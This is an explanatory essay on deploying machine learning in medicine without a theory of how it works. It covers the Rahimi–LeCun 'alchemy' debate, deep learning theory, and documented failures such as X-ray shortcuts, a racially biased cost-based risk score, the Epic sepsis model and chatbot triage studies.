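# Using AI in health care and public debate without a scientific account of how it works

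## What is missing when engineers say they do not understand these systems?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, social platforms use it to choose which posts each user sees, and chatbots built with it answer questions about symptoms and elections. The people who build these systems often say they do not understand them. They can mean several things by this, some of which matter much more to a patient or a voter than others.

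The best-known version of the complaint comes from Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google. In December 2017, he and Benjamin Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi gave the acceptance speech and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes the written version of the speech, in which he credits alchemists with metallurgy, textile dyes and modern glass-making, but also with the belief that leeches cure diseases. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but the field was now building systems that "govern health care and our participation in civil debate", and for those he wanted "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge". The familiar complaint about "black boxes" is that nobody can follow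 how a finished program reaches its answers. Rahimi said that researchers also did not understand the techniques they used to build the program.

### From examples to parameters

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, and the name for training large, many-layered ones is deep learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. Take a network that reads chest X-rays. Its architecture is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, the parameters, which start at random values. The dataset is a collection of X-rays, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". The task is to reduce a single number, the loss, which is large when the network's answers differ from the labels. The learning rule is usually some version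 of gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, gives each parameter's slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its slope is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the rule changes the parameter to 0.48. The computer updates every parameter at once and repeats this, often many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling, without anyone specifying what pneumonia looks like.

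A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's chatbots, is built by the same method. It is trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers. This post-training gives it habits, such as a polite tone, a tendency to refuse some requests, and more or less readiness to give medical advice. Post-training adjusts the same parameters by the same kind of rule, and it does not produce a readable list of these habits.

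"Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, since anyone with access to the system can record every parameter at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the ingredients interact and the largest systems have hundreds of billions of parameters. The training code specifies how to adjust the parameters, and much the same code works for X-rays or photographs of pets. What the trained network does with an image depends on the parameters, which mean very little individually. Simon and colleagues give the example of telling dogs from cats by the values of the pixels. Nobody can write down a function that does this, which is why people turned to deep learning. Anyone who has the parameters can run the network on a given image and see the answer, but a hospital also wants to know how the network will perform on future patients.

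The recipe does not guarantee that a network will work on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Recht and colleagues took a standard collection of images in ten categories, replaced the labels with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them without changing any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but on new images they were wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing. Learning the random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post by a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as LawrenceC.

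This mattered because the classical theory of learning guaranteed, roughly, that a model that fits its training data will also do well on new data from the same source, provided the range of patterns it can express is small compared with the amount of data. A network that can memorise random labels can express almost any pattern, so the guarantee does not cover it. Yet the same network, trained on true labels, does do well on new images. Techniques that discourage memorisation do not explain this success, since Zhang and colleagues found them neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the result as a puzzle. A perfect score on the training data therefore gives a buyer no evidence that the network has learned anything about the world.

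### Theory, mechanism and experiment

A scientific account of a system is knowledge that lets people predict and explain its behaviour, including under untested conditions. For a neural network, at least three kinds of knowledge could be called a scientific account.

A theory of training would consist of general laws that predict what a network will learn from given data and a given procedure. With such a theory, the makers of the X-ray network could tell in advance whether it would pick up signs of disease or something else that happens to accompany disease in their images. The mechanism of a trained model is the series of internal steps by which it turns a particular image into the word "pneumonia". A radiologist who knew the mechanism could check the network's reasoning, but could not predict from it how the next model will turn out. A separate line of research looks for mechanisms, with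 mixed results. Researchers can also establish regularities by controlled experiment, in which they change one thing, hold the rest fixed and measure what happens. They can do this without a theorem or a look inside the network.

Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) within days of the speech, because most readers had taken it as a plea for theory. They wrote that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and took as their model the experimental physicist, who runs controlled experiments to explain puzzling behaviour in a complex system. They objected to a field in which "experiment" had come to mean beating a benchmark, or trying things until something worked. They also corrected one of the speech's three examples of training that went badly wrong after a trivial change. An ordinary software bug had caused that failure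 by rounding a setting of 0.999 to 1, which led to divisions by zero. The other two examples still held, and showed that changing the order in which the computer added up numbers could lead training to a very different result.

Batch normalization is an example of what they meant. This technique rescales the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next, which makes training faster and more reliable. The accepted explanation was that it steadied the inputs to each layer, which otherwise drift as the layers before it change. In the speech, Rahimi had cited this explanation as something the field repeated without understanding, though he admired the technique. Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalization step and constantly changing the character of the noise, so that the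 inputs drifted severely. If steadier inputs were the reason for the benefit, the noise should have removed it. The networks still trained about as well as before, while the same noise stopped a network without batch normalization from training at all. The team also measured drift in ordinary networks and found at least as much with batch normalization as without it. Engineers kept using the technique even though its standard explanation had failed the test.

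Live Science describes similar proposals that Rahimi and several colleagues made later. They suggested deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones contribute to its performance, and running basic sanity tests on the results. Researchers can also use this method outside the laboratory by varying the hospital that an X-ray comes from, or the posts that a platform shows, and measuring what changes.

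### Devices that came before their theory

Yann LeCun, a researcher at Facebook, replied almost at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always preceded the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because the same kind of thinking had led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years. They worked, but nobody could prove that training them would converge, so the field preferred methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light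 when you know they are somewhere else.

This is a convincing account of how inventions come about. A field that had waited for a theory of training would still be waiting, and there would be no chatbots. But Rahimi and Recht wanted more effort in justification and no less invention, as they explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a researcher's blog post from the same week, makes a similar criticism of LeCun, while agreeing that tricks, evidence and theory each have a part in engineering. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, may do well to begin where the light is good and work outwards.

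The reply is a much weaker answer to the sentence about health care and civil debate, which concerned systems already in use on the public. An astronomer can test a telescope by pointing it at something nearby and walking over to check, but a patient cannot check an X-ray reading this way, because a wrong reading looks exactly like a right one. The steam engine is also an imperfect example. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, concludes from the same history that engineers needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters. Both lessons can be true, since steam power was useful before thermodynamics but people were hurt in the meantime.

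A theory need not be the only acceptable protection. Doctors have used many treatments before anyone knew how they worked, and medicine has relied on trials to find out whether they help. James Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he measured how much steam his model engine wasted. LeCun's argument is compatible with requiring this sort of evidence before a system reaches the public, but it does not include that requirement.

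### Is a theory of training emerging?

LeCun also told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining about its absence, and many people have since done so. Simon and thirteen colleagues published a survey of this work in April 2026. They concede, citing Rahimi's speech, that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", but they argue that a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of mechanics in physics, and base their argument on five lines of work.

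Researchers have found simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly. One kind learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. The mathematics also often becomes easier if a network is treated as infinitely wide, much as the gas law treats a gas as having infinitely many particles. Researchers also look for simple empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws, according to which a model's average error on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. There is also a growing theory of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Networks of different design often arrive at similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause that a theory might describe.

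The work on hyperparameters has produced the clearest practical result, a way to choose the learning rate η in the formula above. If η is too large, training breaks down, and if it is too small, training wastes computing time. Engineers find a good value by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model. They cannot simply test values on a small model, because under ordinary settings the best value falls as the network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as η₀ · widthᶜ and asked which exponents would still allow interesting training in an infinitely wide network. They found only two kinds of behaviour: the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or continue to develop. With the scaling that lets features develop, the best η₀ is nearly constant across widths, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same value for a large one.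 This is a successful prediction about a system that nobody has trained yet, which is what a scientific account should provide, but it only predicts a setting for the training run, which is of no use to a doctor or an election official.

Scaling laws are only slightly closer to what users care about. No framework can yet derive their exponents from first principles in realistic cases. The laws also describe an average, which can stay the same while errors move from one group of patients to another. Simon and colleagues openly say that they aim to describe coarse statistics and average cases, not to guarantee worst-case behavior. They compare their own work, learning mechanics, to physics and the study of mechanisms to biology. They compare the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from learning mechanics. They expect that building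 up to LLMs will take considerable time.

The fullest sceptical reply, LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review*, grants that there will probably be some theory, but finds its applications too weak to justify so confident a title. It says that most of the research has explained facts people already knew, and that engineers who work on LLMs told LawrenceC it had not helped them. The objection most relevant to hospitals and platforms is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so no tool for auditing one. Three days later, after more reading, LawrenceC took some of this back. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the work on infinitely wide networks with cumulative progress and with predictions that practice has confirmed. The stronger claim, that a theory will explain why these networks succeed on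 new data and which features they learn, remains "far from established" according to the same post, and the objection about auditing still stands.

Other sceptics think theorists have been studying the wrong object. In the discussion under the review, one commenter argued that sophisticated theories of learning have been so hard to apply to the most advanced LLMs because the missing part is in the data. LawrenceC doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems. That problem is particularly relevant to a hospital that buys a finished model, because the model was trained on data from patients elsewhere and no theory yet predicts how it will behave with the hospital's own.

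## Why do medical prediction models fail in hospitals after passing their tests?

Without a theory of how a model works, developers rely on testing it. They set aside part of their data at random, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the part they set aside. This shows whether the model has only memorised its training examples. But the test patients come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training patients, so a good score is evidence only about patients like them. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers try the finished model on people or places that played no part in building it.

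Researchers often summarise the result of either test with a number called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%), so recognizing where an image came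 from could help predict the diagnosis. A neural network trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Other results suggest that the network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, although this gap alone does not show that. Within a single hospital, where knowing the source of an X-ray cannot help to rank patients, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients reached 0.861. Another network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

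In a controlled experiment, the team then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested the two networks only on images from the original hospitals would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Part of the original difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals came from labelling, since Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

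Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department group and 41.1% in the inpatient group.

Two years later, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models. Their training data, like that of the published models, combined two unrelated collections. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 X-rays of people without the disease from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering,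 therefore predicted the label perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models they trained on the Spanish images, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, also did badly elsewhere.

To find out what the models had relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team also trained a separate network to alter X-rays so that negative ones looked positive and positive ones looked negative. The network changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and edges.

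Neither method proves that the markers affected the diagnosis, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the models again. This changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two collections. The models did use some real signs of disease, but the team concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

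### A wrong target

A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments, and they choose these patients with commercial risk scores. The industry estimates that it applies such scores to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was meant to predict, which outside researchers rarely get.

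The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that level, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

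The explanation was that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, not their health. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, because they received less care for the same need. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how ill they were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

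Testing the algorithm in another city would not have exposed this bias if the test had also measured costs, as was normal practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The hospital's doctors, who made most of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, corrected very little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

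### Equal scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts like the one in the pneumonia data improve a model's test score, so any procedure that selects for the best score will tend to produce models that use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data, just as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions. This matters when models with equal scores behave differently on other data, because the developer cannot tell from the test which one to use.

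The team showed this by training the same system repeatedly and changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, the starting values of the parameters. The effect is clearest in a standard classifier of everyday photographs. Fifty versions averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

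They found similar, though less dramatic, effects in medical systems. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar AUCs on the standard test, but their AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training images. Two of the versions gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. In a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy for particular skin types also depended on the random seed. This evidence is weaker because only one skin type seemed to show more variation than chance would easily explain.

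One revealing case was a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors diagnose it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Staff measure creatinine in most patients in a routine morning test, and order extra samples at other times for patients who need closer watching. The time of a test therefore reflects the staff's concern as well as the state of the patient's kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model on the records of 703,782 patients, and all had similar scores. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the versions did worse and the differences between them grew. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random seed reversed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients.

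The team also trained a version without the time of day, and in a preliminary result it scored just as well on the ordinary test. When a model does not need a shortcut to score well, developers who know about the shortcut can remove it without losing accuracy. Without a theory of training, developers cannot predict whether a model will rely on a shortcut. They have to train several versions and compare them, and a result for one version may not hold after they retrain it.

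### Changed conditions and the Epic Sepsis Model

Even a model without these faults can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, admits different patients or changes how it treats them. It also matters when in a patient's care doctors use the model. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network trained on X-rays of treated patients may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and still need a diagnosis.

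The best-documented failure in routine use concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to figures cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63.

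With alerts for scores of 6 or higher, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, figures that Patient Safety Solutions, a publisher of advice on hospital safety, described as "less than stellar". Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Neither rate tells a nurse how likely an alert is to be true, because that also depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, it occurred in about 7% of stays. The expected results for 1,000 stays are:

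| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model misses 47 of the 70 cases, and only 23 of the 181 alerts (about 13%) are true. The proportions in the actual study were similar. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. Doctors had also noticed many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 stays with alerts to find one such patient.

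These figures can get worse just because sepsis is less common among a hospital's patients. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 2% of stays involved sepsis, 1,000 stays would produce about 7 true alerts and 167 false ones, and the share of alerts that were true would fall from 13% to 4%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity change as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

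The model had other faults besides its sensitivity to local conditions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or health systems. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score could partly reflect that decision. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists both features among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance.

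Even a simple model can fail in these ways. The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk. A person can read such a formula, unlike a network with millions of parameters, but this did not protect patients from a poor choice of target or inputs.

### Do newer models have the same faults?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also adjust it using their own past records. Wong and colleagues followed its use across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version running silently on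 the same patients.

Local conditions still made a large difference. The new version did worst at two hospitals that treat especially complex cases. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it intended. Even when hospitals set their own thresholds, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

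The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if basic blood count results are not yet available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The doctors could also see the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis used to judge the model. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version.

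Replacing a faulty model also takes a long time. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without checking them on their own patients.

Shortcuts have persisted in medical imaging too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names them as a major reason why the first year of the pandemic produced so few usable X-ray models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. Researchers can now look for some shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones. The networks could separate them this way in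 COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, the Spanish collection BIMCV, had also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's second dataset. The team combined them with negative images from another source, and models took shortcuts in the combined dataset. A collection may therefore pass such a check and still create a shortcut when a developer merges it with another.

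Many newer imaging systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad range of images and then adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, where the images show slices of tissue, some of these models have memorised which medical centre a sample came from, according to *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025). The paper also mentions models that predicted patients' survival from patterns specific to a medical centre. The 2018 pneumonia network used the same kind of information. Regulators have already approved pathology products such as Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen for detecting cancer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) states that most current pathology models lack the years of validation that support established medical devices, and that researchers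 have not studied their failures enough outside carefully selected datasets. The available evidence shows that newer models can have the same faults as older ones, but not how often these faults harm patients.

### What better testing would have caught

External validation showed that the first Epic model performed poorly, and it did not require knowing how the model calculated its scores. The Michigan team needed their own patients' records, the model's scores and a clinical definition of sepsis. A hospital could have made the same comparison before it turned on the alerts.

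A single external test can also give false reassurance. Zech and colleagues trained one network only on NIH images and another only on Mount Sinai images. Each did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. A developer who had tested only in Indiana might have concluded that both would work anywhere. Testing at several hospitals would probably have revealed the problem, but not its cause.

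To find the bias in the risk score, someone had to notice that cost was standing in for illness, and then compare the scores with patients' health. Testing at more hospitals would not have revealed the bias as long as evaluators compared predicted costs with actual costs. Finding it required knowing what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, but not how the algorithm worked internally.

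Testing alone is least likely to catch shortcuts that work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men at two hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut at both and pass an external validation. Testing alone was also inadequate for a well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk, because the pattern it had learned was real. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients. Their evidence supports a slightly different requirement, because the saliency maps only suggested what to investigate, and confirmation came from exchanging the markers.

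That exchange and the shift in the recorded times of the kidney patients' tests were both controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Each revealed part of what a model relied on, but tested only a feature that somebody already suspected. The pneumonia network had almost seven million parameters, and no one could list in advance every X-ray feature it might use. At Mount Sinai, the researchers discovered only after looking through the X-rays by hand that the emergency department's scanner stored its images with black and white reversed.

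## Do test scores predict how safely a medical chatbot advises the public?

Most tests of medical chatbots leave out the member of the public who would use them. A hospital's sepsis model takes its inputs from the patient's record, but a chatbot depends on this person to decide which symptoms to mention and then what to do about the answer.

Many of these tests are examinations, and LLMs now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Others use vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* traces the usual method to a 2015 study of websites and apps that suggest diagnoses. In that study, two physicians agreed on how urgently the patient in each of 45 vignettes needed care. A researcher then entered the cases into the programs and counted the correct answers. Most later studies have used the same method. Doctors call the decision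 about urgency triage. Its most dangerous error is under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires.

### What people did with the advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three LLMs alone and with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one of the LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Participants imagined they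 were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

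Information was lost both before and after the models suggested conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 16 began with only some of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A larger loss came afterwards, since fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, which suggests that participants could not tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

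The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard collection of licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with LLMs instructed to act as patients. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results varied much less. For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated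 patients chose the right action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did. A developer could not have used either test to find the scenarios people would get wrong.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. The participants were also not ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the experiment in an argument against letting LLMs triage patients with little or no supervision, and concludes that the problem with current models is not a lack of knowledge.

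Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. A chatbot that asks questions might recover some of the information Bean's participants left out.

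Researchers at Google tested this idea on people with real symptoms in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots based on the same Gemini model. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to ask for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked whether the list included the diagnosis the participant had received from a clinician. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. A list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. This is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first loss, but the study did not test the second, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from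 it. They also did not measure advice about urgency, and they had no group without AI.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical cases, one with findings such as laboratory results and one with only symptoms and medical history. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included a remark such as one from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one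 of four levels of urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, always by choosing C. It also advised too much care for 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home. In one vignette, a 36-year-old with asthma was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours, and the test results included signs of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly called the patient's ability to speak in full sentences reassuring.

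A companion's remarks playing down the symptoms had a significant effect only in borderline cases, for which the doctors had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of these cases with such a remark and in 3.3% without one (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is evidence that a companion's remark can change the advice. It is much weaker evidence that the remark makes the advice more dangerous, because only 21 of the 40 shifts in the two groups combined were towards less urgent care.

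The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, the ones for which "emergency department now" was the single correct answer. They were the two versions of the asthma case and two versions of a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. With 16 conditions each, they produced 64 responses, and 33 of these recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 28 of the 33 were for the asthma case. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these would reduce the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. But the added cases are easier, and the team ran them more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the product.

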